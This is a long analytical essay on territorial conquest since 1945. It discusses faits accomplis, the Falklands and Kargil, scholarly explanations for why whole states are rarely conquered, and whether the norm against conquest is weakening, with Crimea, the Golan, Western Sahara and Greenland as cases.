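The true decline may be larger. Altman probably missed more minor incidents from the 1920s than from the 1990s, because the earlier records are much thinner. But his data begin in 1918, so he compares the years after 1945 with an unusually violent period. Zacher's figures suggest that a comparison with the nineteenth century would show a smaller decline.

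The Economist used Altman's data to report that violent attempts to take territory had fallen from about one a year to almost none, "if small islands and unpopulated areas are excluded". Altman, however, found that seizures of small places with few people and no garrison have not declined. Both can be true because such places make up most of what states still try to take.

Whether to exclude empty islands from a count of conquests depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know how many people suffer under foreign conquest can leave them out with little effect on the answer. But a government that occupies an empty island is still taking territory by force, and it may start a war that kills people elsewhere. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, points out that nuclear powers have fought each other twice, both times over small pieces of land.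 China and the Soviet Union fought over a river island in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought over mountain posts near Kargil, in Kashmir, in 1999.

### How a fait accompli works

Most of the seizures in Altman's data are faits accomplis, in which a state quickly takes a limited piece of territory and hopes the victim will accept the loss rather than go to war. In Altman's analogy, an armed robber can shoot a man and take his wallet (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or snatch it and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back (fait accompli). Iraq used brute force against Kuwait, Germany obtained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia by coercion, and Russia took Crimea by fait accompli.

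The challenger picks a piece of land that the victim values but might not fight for. It occupies the land quickly, often by surprise, before the victim can send reinforcements, and then stops. The victim could still counter-attack, but it must decide whether to start or widen a war over land it has already lost. If it decides not to, the challenger keeps the land.

A worked example shows why the target has to be small. Suppose that a challenger values a piece of land at 10 and would lose 40 if its seizure led to war. If the victim gives way with probability *q*, the challenger's average payoff is

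10*q* − 40(1 − *q*),

which is positive only when *q* is above 0.8. If *q* is 0.9, the seizure is worth 5 on average. Taking a whole province might be worth 30, but if the chance that the victim gives way then drops to one-half, the average payoff is 15 − 20, or −5. A larger prize makes the gamble worse whenever the risk of war grows faster than the value of the land.

The challenger has to guess *q*. The National Interest said in 2018 that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had tried to take Kyiv instead of Crimea. Russia did try to take Kyiv in 2022, and Ukraine fought. About a third of the distinct land grabs in the 2017 data provoked an immediate attempt to retake the territory, though most did not lead to war.

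### Why threats rarely win territory

States have almost stopped gaining territory through threats alone. According to the 2017 article, as quoted by The National Interest, 13 publicly declared threats led a state to give up territory between 1918 and 2016. Only two of these came from 1945 on, compared with 82 land grabs. The rate of successful threats fell from about one every two and a half years before 1945 to one every 36 years afterward.

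The comparison somewhat understates threats relative to land grabs, because a land grab counts even if the victim soon recovers the territory, whereas a threat counts only if the victim gives in. The data also leave out threats made in private and any land a state offered because it expected a threat. Including these could add several cases but is unlikely to close a gap of 41 to one.

Coercion requires more of both sides than a fait accompli does. The challenger has to convince the victim that it will attack, and the victim has to give up its own land publicly, knowing that this may invite further demands. In a fait accompli, the challenger takes the land without the victim's cooperation. Altman notes that it can do this without a credible threat, though credibility helps it keep the land afterwards.

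### Small, empty and undefended places

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* reports that since 1945, challengers have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Inhabitants may resist, and a government that abandons its citizens is likely to suffer politically at home. Seizing a garrisoned place probably requires killing or capturing soldiers, which makes it much harder for the victim to accept the loss quietly.

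This is why even a weak garrison can deter a seizure. Strategists call such a force a tripwire because it is meant to ensure that an attack sets off a larger response. The American, British and French troops in West Berlin during the Cold War could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but the Soviet Union could not have taken it without fighting all three countries. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best protection against a fait accompli, and that Japan is taking a serious risk by stationing no troops on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. He also warns that sending troops to a disputed place can provoke the other side.

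Some territory lacks a garrison for only part of the year. In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers moved into mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops usually left during the cold months. India discovered them in May and fought for more than two months to push them back. Altman suggests that China could similarly occupy positions in the Spratly Islands that another country's troops had evacuated because of a storm.

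In the doctoral thesis *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, Altman (2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one side looks for gains it can make on its own and the other draws red lines to prevent them. A red line is especially vulnerable if it is unclear about what it covers. A promise to defend "our territory", for example, may not deter a landing on a disputed reef, because the challenger can doubt that the promise applies there.

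Islands have been particularly safe targets. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which 28 are distinct cases, and only one led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. When China took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in January 1974, the United States stayed out of the fighting, although South Vietnam was its ally.

### The Falklands, 1982

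Argentina's invasion of the Falklands was the only island seizure that led to war. Argentina had claimed the islands since the nineteenth century, and its military government had some reason to think Britain would not fight for them. In 1976 Argentina had set up a base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island much farther south, and Britain had protested but left the base alone. In 1981 the British government announced it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship in the region to save money.

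Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants and a garrison of fewer than a hundred Royal Marines, on 2 April 1982. They had orders to avoid killing British personnel, and none of the defenders died. Argentina planned to leave a small force on the islands and negotiate from there. This fits the pattern of a fait accompli, in which the challenger wants to avoid a war and has no plan for winning one.

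Britain sent a naval task force within days of Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands and recaptured them by 14 June. About 900 people died. General Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of the Argentine junta, lost power that week, and an elected government took over the following year.

Argentina misjudged how much Britain would mind the loss. The Falklands had little economic value, but unlike Southern Thule they were inhabited, and nearly all the islanders wanted to remain British. The British marines surrendered after a short fight, and newspapers printed photographs of them lying face down. Margaret Thatcher's government could hardly have survived accepting the defeat. Argentina might have succeeded if it had waited, because Britain was planning to sell one of its two aircraft carriers and retire the other.

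The war shows how much harm a wrong guess can do, but it is the only such case in a century, so it does not show that seizing islands is usually dangerous. The announcement of *Taking Territory* attributes many wars since 1945 to miscalculated faits accomplis, a strategy meant to gain territory without war. Seizing territory on land may be riskier than seizing islands because the victim can often reach the place without a navy, as India did at Kargil.

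### Why armies seize land of little value

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material value of disputed land and ethnic ties to its inhabitants largely fail to explain why states have seized territory since 1945. They suggest that people more often seize territory "to be seen seizing it". Officers can win promotion or political office with a successful operation, especially in countries where the military plays a large role in politics.

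In the earlier example, a country that gains 10 from a seizure and loses 40 from a war should act only if the victim is more than 80 percent likely to give way. But an officer whose career would gain 10 from success and lose only 5 from a war would act whenever that probability was above one-third. Officers may therefore favour operations that are bad for the country, and a government that depends on the army may find it hard to refuse them.

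The Falklands war fits this account well. Admiral Jorge Anaya, the head of the Argentine navy, had long wanted to take the islands, and he backed Galtieri's rise to the presidency a few months before the invasion. Kargil also fits to some extent. General Pervez Musharraf, the head of Pakistan's army, helped plan the operation, and the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, later said that the army had not properly informed him. Musharraf denied this. The failed seizure did not end Musharraf's career, and he overthrew Sharif in October 1999.

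Political leaders can also have domestic motives for seizing land. The thesis *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* finds that states seize land more often when domestic turbulence increases. It also finds that seizures are more likely to escalate when the ruler is at high risk of overthrow and knows too little about the opponent. The Falklands are one of its case studies, but that case cannot show whether officers' ambitions or rulers' fears matter more, because Argentina's rulers were officers who faced protests and an economic crisis at home.

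Some of the land may also be worth more than it appears. A habitable island can give its owner rights to fish and to seabed minerals up to 200 nautical miles away. The posts near Kargil overlooked the main road that supplied Indian troops farther north. Altman and Lee's explanation is most convincing where a place has neither resources nor military importance and officers have enough political influence to bring about the operation. It does little to explain Crimea, which had a large population and Russia's main Black Sea naval base, and which a civilian president decided to take.

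## Why the conquest of whole states nearly stopped

After 1945, governments kept seizing small pieces of land but almost never tried to conquer an entire recognized state. Student notes on Fazal's 2004 article report a hazard ratio of about 0.06 for violent state death in the post-war years, after controlling for buffer status, military power and alliances. The notes are the only source for this figure, but the unadjusted rate of state deaths per state-year fell similarly.

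The ratio depends on very few post-war deaths. If South Vietnam and Kuwait were the only post-1945 cases among Fazal's 35 violent state deaths, a standard rough calculation gives the ratio a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.01 to 0.25. Even at the top of that range, the risk fell by three-quarters.

Luck might account for part of the fall, because violent state deaths came in clusters. Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union ended about a dozen states between 1939 and 1941, and wars on that scale are so rare that eighty years without one could be luck. But even if those dozen deaths are excluded, the earlier rate would have produced roughly two dozen more between 1946 and 2022, and only two to six occurred.

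Scholars have proposed several causes, and these differ in which conquests they would make rare and when.

| Explanation | What should have declined | When |
|---|---|---|
| Norm against taking territory | Forcible border changes of every size, but not regime change | As governments accepted the rule, from 1919 to 1970 |
| Fear of war | Conquests likely to start a war, but not safe ones | When war became more frightening |
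| Falling profits | Conquest for economic gain, above all by or of rich countries | Gradually |
| Nuclear weapons | Attacks on nuclear powers and their allies | From the late 1940s |
| Two-bloc Cold War | Attacks on either superpower's allies | Until about 1990, with a possible return afterwards |
| Nationalist resistance | Conquest and long occupation of populated places | Gradually |

### The rule and American power

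Fazal attributes the decline mainly to the territorial integrity norm. She uses Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's definition of a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". She argues that some governments have absorbed this norm so deeply that they would never consider breaking it. Others comply because they want stability and territorial disputes have caused many wars, or because they fear punishment. She also counts governments with no territorial ambitions as complying, but they would leave their neighbours alone even without the norm, so their restraint is not evidence for it.

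Zacher judged the norm's strength largely by what happened to borders. In his figures, 27 percent of territorial conflicts between 1951 and 2000 redistributed territory, compared with 67 to 90 percent in earlier half-centuries. O'Mahoney (2024), in *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, reports that Altman applied consistent coding rules and found that the share fell only to 59 percent. O'Mahoney also objects that scholars have tended to observe a pattern in behaviour and then explain it with a norm. The objection is serious, because a fall in conquest cannot be both the evidence for a norm and what the norm explains.

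Treaties and votes are separate evidence that governments accepted the rule against conquest, but many accepted it well before conquest nearly stopped. Goettlich's *Could conquest return?* says that American diplomats first persuaded other governments of the rule about a century ago. A written rule was clearly not enough, since Germany, Italy and Japan all signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in 1928 and within about a decade were all taking over other countries.

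In her 2007 book, Fazal argues that the norm against conquest needed a powerful enforcer, and that the United States imposed it on other countries. American support for the norm had been unreliable before the Second World War. Woodrow Wilson promoted territorial integrity once the United States had completed its own westward expansion, and he did not respond to Egyptian and Indian appeals for independence. Franklin Roosevelt was willing to recognize Germany's conquest of Austria if this would limit war in Europe. After 1945 the United States was much stronger than its allies, and its leaders considered enforcing the norm essential to a stable world.

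South Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990 fit this account. In each case a neighbour overran most or all of the country, and American-led forces drove it out. But the United States did not oppose conquest consistently, so a would-be conqueror could expect American resistance only in some places. After driving the invaders out of South Korea, American-led forces crossed into North Korea and tried to unify the peninsula themselves. In 1975 Congress refused further emergency military aid to South Vietnam as it collapsed, and President Gerald Ford assured Indonesia's President Suharto of American understanding the day before Indonesia invaded East Timor.

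Other governments were no more consistent. *International Responses to Territorial Conquest* (2009) reports that they did not condemn most post-war conquests, and that they openly accepted conquests as often as they condemned them. The paper concludes that conquest is probably rare for reasons other than non-recognition. O'Mahoney counted 21 cases between 1932 and 2014 in which governments considered refusing to recognize the results of force, and in ten of them they kept refusing.

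These counts probably understate the deterrent effect of condemnation. A government that expected a strong reaction may never have invaded, so the conquests on record are disproportionately those whose planners expected a mild one. The mild response to India's seizure of Goa is therefore weak evidence of how other states would have responded to an attempt to annex Belgium.

### Regime change instead of annexation

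Some of Fazal's best evidence concerns what invaders did after they won. The Soviet Union in Hungary, Vietnam in Cambodia, and the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq were all able to change borders, but none annexed the country it had invaded. If governments had given up conquest only because they thought invasion was too dangerous or occupation too expensive, they should have given up these invasions too, since replacing a government requires winning the same war as annexing the country. A rule against changing borders better explains why they invaded but left the borders as they were.

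But annexation is also a much larger commitment than regime change. The conqueror has to govern and pay for a new province indefinitely and decide what rights to give its people. In 1956 Soviet leaders wanted Hungary to stay in the Warsaw Pact, and a loyal government in Budapest could ensure that at far less expense than making Hungary a Soviet republic. Fazal herself notes that the rivalry between two superpowers allowed both regime change and stable borders.

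Regime change also predates the norm. Austrian troops restored the king of Naples to full power in 1821, and French troops did the same for the king of Spain in 1823, but neither Austria nor France annexed the country it invaded. Showing that the norm made regime change a substitute for annexation would require evidence that imposed regime changes became more common as annexations became rarer, or that particular governments wanted land and settled for a friendly regime. Fazal's examples suggest the second but do not establish it.

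Iraq first tried regime change in Kuwait. Two days after the invasion, it announced a "provisional free government", supposedly made up of Kuwaiti revolutionaries. It could not find credible Kuwaitis to lead this government, and it annexed the country four days after the announcement. Saddam Hussein evidently saw some advantage in appearing not to take territory, but the norm did not stop him when the pretence failed.

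### Fear of war

Many scholars have argued that the norm against conquest made it rare, and that war declined partly as a result. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman argues instead that changes in conquest are a symptom of war's decline, because governments gave up the kinds of conquest most likely to start a war.

Altman's main evidence is his finding that seizures of small places with few people and no garrison did not decline. A rule against taking land by force should have reduced seizures of reefs as well as capital cities, whereas fear of war should have reduced only those that risked war. According to O'Mahoney's summary, unpopulated places made up 28 percent of conquest attempts before 1980 and 60 percent afterwards, and the share of undefended places rose from 31 to 60 percent.

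A higher share of safe targets would be ambiguous evidence on its own, because that share rises automatically when governments stop attacking dangerous ones. The continued frequency of low-risk seizures counts against the norm. Still, people often obey a rule more strictly when the offence is serious. The rule against theft can still influence an employee who takes stationery home from the office but would never rob a bank. Other governments are also more likely to punish the conquest of a UN member than the seizure of an empty island, so fear of punishment could produce the same pattern as fear of war.

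Scholars also disagree about whether war has declined at all. O'Mahoney cites a 2019 analysis in which the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that wars had not become less deadly and that the rate at which states start conflicts had not fallen steadily over the long run. If Braumoeller is right, a general decline of war cannot explain the decline of conquest. Altman could reply that the relevant wars are large invasions, which did become rarer. But a large invasion is very close to an attempt at conquest, so this explanation would be nearly circular.

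Altman's account also needs a reason why governments came to fear war more. The destruction of the Second World War and the invention of nuclear weapons are obvious candidates, and they may also help explain the norm. An E-International Relations essay cites Zacher for the idea that governments protected existing borders partly because they feared that revising them could set off a third world war. If so, fear of war and the norm are less like rival explanations, because governments adopted the norm to reduce a danger they already feared.

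### Whether conquest pays

Governments might have stopped conquering countries because conquest no longer made the conquerors richer. Fazal mentions one version of this argument, that growing trade let countries obtain one another's resources without force. The timing fits this version poorly. Trade was already extensive before the First World War, when European states were conquering much of Africa and Asia, and it did not regain its 1913 share of world output until around the 1970s.

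Another explanation is that modern economies are hard to plunder, because a conqueror can carry off grain or gold but needs willing workers and managers to run a factory. Peter Liberman tested this idea in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) and concluded that a ruthless occupier can extract a great deal from an industrial society. His cases included German rule in Western Europe during both world wars, the Japanese empire in Asia and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. By 1941 France was paying Germany roughly a third of its national output.

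Liberman argued that modernization helps an occupier. A rich country produces much more than its people need to survive, so the occupier can take more. Its railways, records and police also make the population easier to control, as long as the occupier is prepared to use terror. People with jobs and families to protect may hate the occupation and still go to work. Resistance was more effective when an occupier was less brutal or less secure. After France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 to collect reparations in coal, German miners and railway workers refused for months to cooperate.

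Stephen Brooks replied in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* (1999) that Liberman's cases came from an earlier kind of economy. In 1940 a conqueror could capture a steelworks along with the mines that supplied it. Multinational companies have since spread production across many countries, so an occupied factory may depend on parts, designs and customers abroad. Foreign investors are likely to leave, and skilled people may emigrate or do only the work that the occupier can monitor. Brooks concluded that conquering the most advanced countries now brings much smaller economic gains.

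Dispersed production is a plausible reason why nobody today would invade the Netherlands for its industry. It explains the post-war decline less well, because companies dispersed their production mainly in the last decades of the twentieth century, when conquest was already rare. It also explains little about countries that depend on raw materials. Iraq invaded Kuwait partly for its oil, and a conqueror can sell oil as long as buyers will take it.

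*Crude Calculations* (2021), by Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz, examines how productivity relates to whether conquest is profitable. In general, the more productive a country is, the more output it loses by turning workers into soldiers. Suppose an occupation needs one soldier for every 50 inhabitants, so that a country of 10 million people requires 200,000. If each soldier could have produced $10,000 a year at home, the occupation costs the conqueror $2 billion a year in lost output. If each could have produced $100,000, it costs $20 billion. If the occupied country's oil brings in $8 billion a year, the poorer conqueror makes $6 billion a year and the richer one loses $12 billion, before counting the cost of weapons or sanctions.

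If this reasoning is right, rich countries should have given up conquest first, and poorer ones should have continued where there were valuable resources to take. That fits some of the record after 1945, when Iraq, Indonesia, Morocco and North Vietnam attempted large conquests and Western European states did not. But productivity grows by a few percent a year, which could explain a gradual decline but not, by itself, a sharp break in 1945, just after Germany and Japan, two of the more industrialized countries of the time, had conquered much of Europe and Asia.

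Profit also explains little about the motives of recent conquerors. Altman and Lee found that the material value of disputed places largely fails to explain which ones states have seized since 1945. North Vietnam fought for decades to unify the country under communist rule, though no plausible revenue could have justified the war. A government that wants national unity, security or prestige may conquer territory even if it loses money by doing so.

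### Nuclear weapons, the Cold War and nationalist resistance

Nuclear weapons make it extremely dangerous to conquer a state that has them or a close ally of one. They probably help explain why the Soviet Union never attacked West Germany. But most states that survived after 1945 had neither nuclear weapons nor a firm promise of protection from a country that had them. Nuclear deterrence therefore cannot explain why states such as Zambia, Nepal and Tanzania survived. It also did not always prevent attacks on nuclear-armed countries. Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982.

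The indirect effect of nuclear weapons may have been larger. Many states died in wars between great powers, often because they lay in the path of an invading army. If nuclear weapons prevented another such war, they also protected countries that no nuclear power had promised to defend. But nuclear weapons can also protect a conqueror. Fazal notes that no coalition fought to expel Russia from Ukraine as one had expelled Iraq from Kuwait, and that Russia is much stronger than Iraq was and has nuclear weapons.

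The Cold War divided much of the world into two blocs, each with a superpower that had reason to stop the other from gaining territory. A government that attacked an ally of either superpower risked facing that superpower's army. However, Fazal's argument about buffer states suggests that such an intense rivalry should have made the countries between the two blocs less safe, yet Austria, Finland and Yugoslavia all survived. The superpowers may have had less reason to race for territory once each could threaten the other's cities directly with missiles.

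The end of the Cold War allows a better test than its beginning, because the two-bloc system disappeared while the norm and nuclear weapons remained. If the blocs had been the main restraint on conquest, it should have returned in the 1990s. But in the three decades after Kuwait, no state annexed another recognized state. The only violent state deaths by Fazal's definition were Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States imposed new governments. The Cold War may have helped start the decline, but it was not necessary to sustain it. The test is imperfect, though, because the Soviet collapse also left the United States freer to enforce the norm.

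Nationalist resistance can make an occupation do the conqueror more harm than good. After 1945, the Dutch in Indonesia and the French in Vietnam and Algeria failed to hold territory that they had once ruled with fairly small forces. Other governments could learn from these failures. But nationalism had been strong in much of Europe since the nineteenth century, and it did not deter Hitler or Stalin. Governments that underestimate the harm resistance will do them may still invade.

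Resistance helps explain the choice of targets. An uninhabited island has nobody to resist, so a government that feared guerrilla war would choose one over a province. A government that feared war with the victim or foreign condemnation would make the same choice, so the turn towards empty places that Altman documents fits at least three explanations.

### Why the date cannot separate the causes

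According to the notes on her 2004 article, Fazal suggested that the two-bloc system, rising occupation costs and the norm against conquest had probably worked together, and that the question needed more research. Her statistical model could not separate their effects because it represents the post-war period by a variable that is 0 up to 1945 and 1 afterwards. The coefficient on that variable combines the effects of everything that changed around that time and is not included elsewhere in the model.

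A hazard ratio of 0.06 corresponds to a coefficient of about −2.8, its natural logarithm. Suppose a researcher replaced the single variable with one for the norm and another for nuclear weapons. If both were 0 before 1945 and 1 afterwards, they would be identical in every state-year, and the model could estimate only their sum:

β(norm) + β(nuclear) = −2.8

A norm effect of −2.8 with no nuclear effect would fit the data exactly as well as the reverse. So would an effect of −1.4 for each, in which case either one alone would cut the risk to about a quarter of its former level and the two together would cut it to about 6 percent. Another fifty years of data would not help separate the two effects, since both variables would still be 1 in every new year.

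The causes did not all appear at once. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, trade grew over decades, and states joined treaties in different years. But with so few violent state deaths after 1945, researchers cannot learn much from these differences in timing. The causes may also have depended on one another. American power helped enforce the UN Charter, and the fear of nuclear war gave even rival governments a reason to respect existing borders. If the norm against conquest worked only because of those conditions, there is no correct way to divide the credit among them.

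Comparing different states in the same years is more informative, because nuclear weapons, world trade and American power changed for all of them together.

### Direct tests of the rule

*The Vanishing Peace*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, San Diego, makes such a comparison between neighbouring countries with settled borders and those with contested ones. It covers all neighbouring countries between 1816 and 2001. The norm should protect settled borders best, because everyone knows where they are and who would be violating them. The thesis finds that as the norm grew stronger, neighbours with settled borders became far less likely to go to war than similar neighbours with contested borders.

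An invented example shows why this is better evidence than a simple fall over time. Suppose that wars per 1,000 years fell from 12 to 6 among contested neighbours and from 10 to 2 among settled neighbours. Whatever halved the rate among contested neighbours, perhaps nuclear weapons or trade, would presumably have halved it among settled neighbours too, to 5. The further fall from 5 to 2 needs another explanation, and the norm is a good candidate.

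The comparison has its own weakness, because friendly neighbours tend to settle their borders. Those with contested borders late in the twentieth century may therefore be the most hostile pairs left, and the gap could widen even if the norm had no effect. The thesis also measures war, which is related to conquest but not the same.

A second finding in the thesis is harder to explain by selection alone. Before 1919, neighbours that had settled borders when a war began were less likely to sign a peace agreement at its end, and afterwards they were more likely to. Earlier agreements gave the winner new territory, but later ones generally restored the old border or referred the dispute to arbitration. Neither nuclear weapons nor falling profits would obviously lead governments to treat the pre-war border as the natural place to stop.

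Hensel, Allison and Khanani (2009), in *Territorial Integrity Treaties and Armed Conflict over Territory*, measured the strength of the norm by the treaties that states had signed over two centuries. General guarantees of territorial integrity were associated with less armed conflict over territory, but treaties that banned only taking territory by force were associated with more, possibly because states sought them where they already expected trouble.

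They also found that the norm had its strongest effects through pressure from other states that had accepted it, and weaker effects through a state's own treaty commitments. This supports Fazal's view that the reactions of other governments matter. But they found that the treaties typically followed a decline in territorial conflict, which suggests that governments often wrote down a restraint they were already practising. The treaties could still have made that restraint last longer.

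Lemke's findings on the developing world are the hardest to reconcile with a norm against conquest. In *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States*, he reports that deaths there became less likely after 1945 only among territorial contenders, not among recognized states. This is the opposite of what the norm would lead us to expect, since it is supposed to govern how recognized states treat one another, and weak new states should have gained the most from it. Lemke also considered whether the norm could have worked through trade, international organizations or superpower support.

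Gleditsch interprets the result a little less starkly, as a larger fall for contenders than for states, and thinks the book as a whole fits a rule-based international society better than it fits realism. Lemke's broad definition of state death may explain much of the puzzle, since it would probably include a rebel victory like the one in Uganda in 1986. The norm does not forbid civil war, and a rise in state deaths from civil war could hide a fall in conquest by other countries.

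Leaving out the developed world also removes most of the states that Germany and the Soviet Union conquered around the start of the Second World War. This leaves fewer violent deaths of recognized states before 1945, so a decline is harder to detect. Lemke's result is therefore weak evidence against a fall in conquest as Fazal defines it, but stronger evidence that the norm did not make weak governments safer from every kind of overthrow.

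### War as a source of rights

O'Mahoney argues that a rule about territory is too narrow an explanation, because several other practices of war changed in the same period. Governments declared war in about 65 percent of wars in the nineteenth century and 9 percent after 1945, and none has declared war since 1972. More than 70 percent of wars between states before 1950 ended with a peace treaty, compared with 15 percent afterwards. O'Mahoney attributes all this to a single change, which is that governments stopped accepting that victory in war gives a state rights.

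He contrasts Silesia in 1742 with the territories that Israel captured in 1967. Frederick II of Prussia won Silesia from Austria, and a treaty transferred it to him. Maria Theresa of Austria later fought to get it back, but she treated the transfer as a fact. After Israel's victory, other governments refused to accept that military control gave Israel any right to the land.

O'Mahoney expects that once a practice becomes illegitimate, governments that engage in it will describe it as something else, as Russia did when it called its invasion of Ukraine a "special military operation". India successfully presented its seizure of Goa as decolonization, but Argentina failed to do the same with the Falklands. O'Mahoney also expects governments to turn to actions that look less like the forbidden one, such as landing on an empty island, and other governments to refuse to accept rights based on a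 forbidden act.

This theory can explain why small seizures continued while conquests of whole states nearly stopped, which is a problem for a simple version of the norm. A government can plausibly call occupying a reef a police action, but would find it much harder to rename the annexation of a member of the United Nations. The theory also explains changes that profit and nuclear weapons do not, since neither gives a government a reason to fight a war without declaring it.

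Its breadth is also a drawback. A government that avoids war, one that wages war under another name and one that seizes a small island would all be behaving as O'Mahoney expects, so it is hard to say what behaviour would contradict his explanation. Some of the changes may also have separate causes. For example, a government that does not declare war can more easily deny that the laws of war apply to it. The change in attitudes also needs explaining. Governments may have rejected war as a way to settle disputes because they had seen the harm it did in two world wars.

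### How secure borders let some states decay

Before the twentieth century, according to the Center for Systemic Peace, powerful states treated a government's failure to control its territory as an opportunity to expand. Rulers had to raise taxes, maintain an army and secure some loyalty from the population, or risk losing their countries to a neighbour. The UN Charter fixed existing borders and removed much of that risk.

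Boaz Atzili, a political scientist, argues that this security allowed some weak states to decay from within. Fazal illustrates his finding with Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, did not need a strong army to defend his borders, so he was freer to extract the country's resources for himself. He also had a reason to keep the army weak, because a capable one could have overthrown him. When rebels invaded the province of Shaba from Angola in 1977 and 1978, he relied on foreign troops to defeat them.

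In 1996 and 1997, rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda crossed Zaire and overthrew Mobutu. A second war began in 1998 and drew in the armies of several neighbours, which fought over mines and installed or defended governments but did not annex any of the country. The wars caused millions of deaths, mostly from disease and hunger.

Secure borders do not ruin a country by themselves. Botswana became independent in 1966 with no army, and it has been one of the better-governed states in Africa. South Korea and Israel, which faced a real threat of conquest, built strong states. These cases fit Atzili's argument if external danger is one of several pressures that make rulers govern well. Where the other pressures are also missing, a ruler can neglect the state without losing it to a neighbour. Mobutu's mineral income and support from Western governments also protected him from some of those other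 pressures.

Fixed borders may also have prolonged civil wars. Fazal cites the sociologist Ann Hironaka, who found that governments unable to take a weak neighbour's land have intervened in its civil wars instead, which prolonged the fighting and kept the neighbour's government unstable. South Africa did this in Angola in the 1980s by supporting the rebel movement UNITA. Such support could help explain Lemke's result, because a local government has more difficulty destroying a contender with a foreign patron. If so, the norm against conquest helped some unrecognized contenders survive longer by giving neighbouring states a reason to use them as proxies.

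## Whether the rule is weakening

Governments have broken the rule against taking territory many times since 1945, so one more breach does not show that the rule has weakened. A government may also accept the rule but dispute whether it covers its own case, for example by claiming that the land was already its own. The rule would have collapsed if governments no longer made excuses for conquest and other governments routinely accepted the conqueror as the new owner.

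The facts about who used force and who now holds the land are enough to prove a violation, but recognizing a dispute over what the rule means requires looking at how the government justifies itself. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to the rule's exceptions. Fazal applies a similar test in *Conquest Is Back* (2025), writing that the norm will have died when states no longer invoke it or rationalize their actions in its terms.

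Governments could keep making excuses for seizing territory long after people stopped believing them, so Fazal's other test, how third countries respond, is more informative. If the rule were collapsing, similar seizures should meet weaker responses over time, and more governments should recognize the results.

### Crimea and the four regions

Russian troops without insignia seized Crimea at the end of February 2014, and Russia annexed it on 18 March after a hurried referendum. The UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to call on states not to recognize the change in Crimea's status. The United States and the European Union imposed sanctions, but no country sent troops to help Ukraine.

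Russia launched a full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and on 30 September it claimed to annex the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson regions. It had not captured all of this territory, according to Outlook India's *The Price Of Ukraine's NATO Ambition*. The UN General Assembly voted 143 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to condemn the attempt to change Ukraine's borders, according to Fakti.bg's *Lavrov*.

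The share of UN members voting for Ukraine's borders rose from 52 percent in 2014 to 74 percent (143 votes) in 2022, and Western sanctions were much heavier the second time. This suggests the rule has not been steadily weakening, though a vote commits a government to very little, and many countries kept up normal relations with Moscow. In February 2025 the United States voted against a European-backed resolution that reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. The resolution passed with only 93 votes, but it also dealt with how to end the war, so the fall from 143 does not measure opinion on annexation alone. The American vote is more worrying than the lower total if Fazal is right that the norm has depended on American enforcement.

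Russia still bases its arguments on the rule. The Russian state news service Vesti (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov cited the 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations at the Security Council in September. He said that territorial integrity protects only states whose governments represent their whole population, and that Kyiv does not represent the people of Crimea and the Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk regions).

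The passage Lavrov relied on says that the Declaration's section on self-determination does not authorize anyone to break up a state with a representative government. Some lawyers infer that a badly oppressed people may secede from a state that lacks such a government. Even on that reading, the passage does not allow a neighbour to send in its army and annex the land, which the same Declaration forbids. Lavrov's argument is weak, but it is about what the rule means.

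He has also called Kyiv and much of central Ukraine historical Russian land, according to Fakti.bg. This claim goes further, because few borders would be safe if former ownership justified force.

### The Golan Heights

Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and extended its law there in 1981, which amounted to annexation. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously declared the 1981 law void. In March 2019 President Trump recognized the Golan as part of Israel, breaking with the duty not to recognize a forcible acquisition as legal.

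Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said a country could keep land taken in a defensive war. The 1970 Declaration had rejected this exception, so he was reopening an old dispute over the rule's meaning. No other member of the Security Council supported the American decision, and the European Union said its position had not changed. The rule survived fairly well, although once Israel had American support, it had little reason to care what most of these governments thought.

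Western Sahara is stronger evidence that the rule is weakening. The United States recognized Morocco's claim in December 2020, in return for Morocco opening relations with Israel, and France adopted much the same position in July 2024. In October 2025 the Security Council endorsed Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as the basis for negotiations. Acceptance of the claim has spread, half a century after the invasion. But Western Sahara was a Spanish colony when Morocco invaded, so those who accept the claim can say that no state lost territory.

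### Greenland

Trump's demand for Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, was a threat, and no conquest followed. He first spoke of buying the island, which the rule allows if the owner freely agrees to sell. He also refused to rule out force, though lawyers can disagree about whether that amounts to a threat that the UN Charter forbids.

Trump's demand for Greenland became more serious in January 2026. Leaders of seven European countries, including Denmark, declared that only Denmark and Greenland could decide the island's future, and several governments sent small numbers of troops to the island. Trump announced tariffs on eight European countries to force a sale. On 21 January he said he would not use force, and he dropped the tariffs after talks with Mark Rutte, the head of NATO.

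If Denmark had sold Greenland because of the tariffs, the treaty might have been valid, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention does not cover economic pressure. The Greenlanders would still have had a say, because Danish law has recognized their right to self-determination since 2009.

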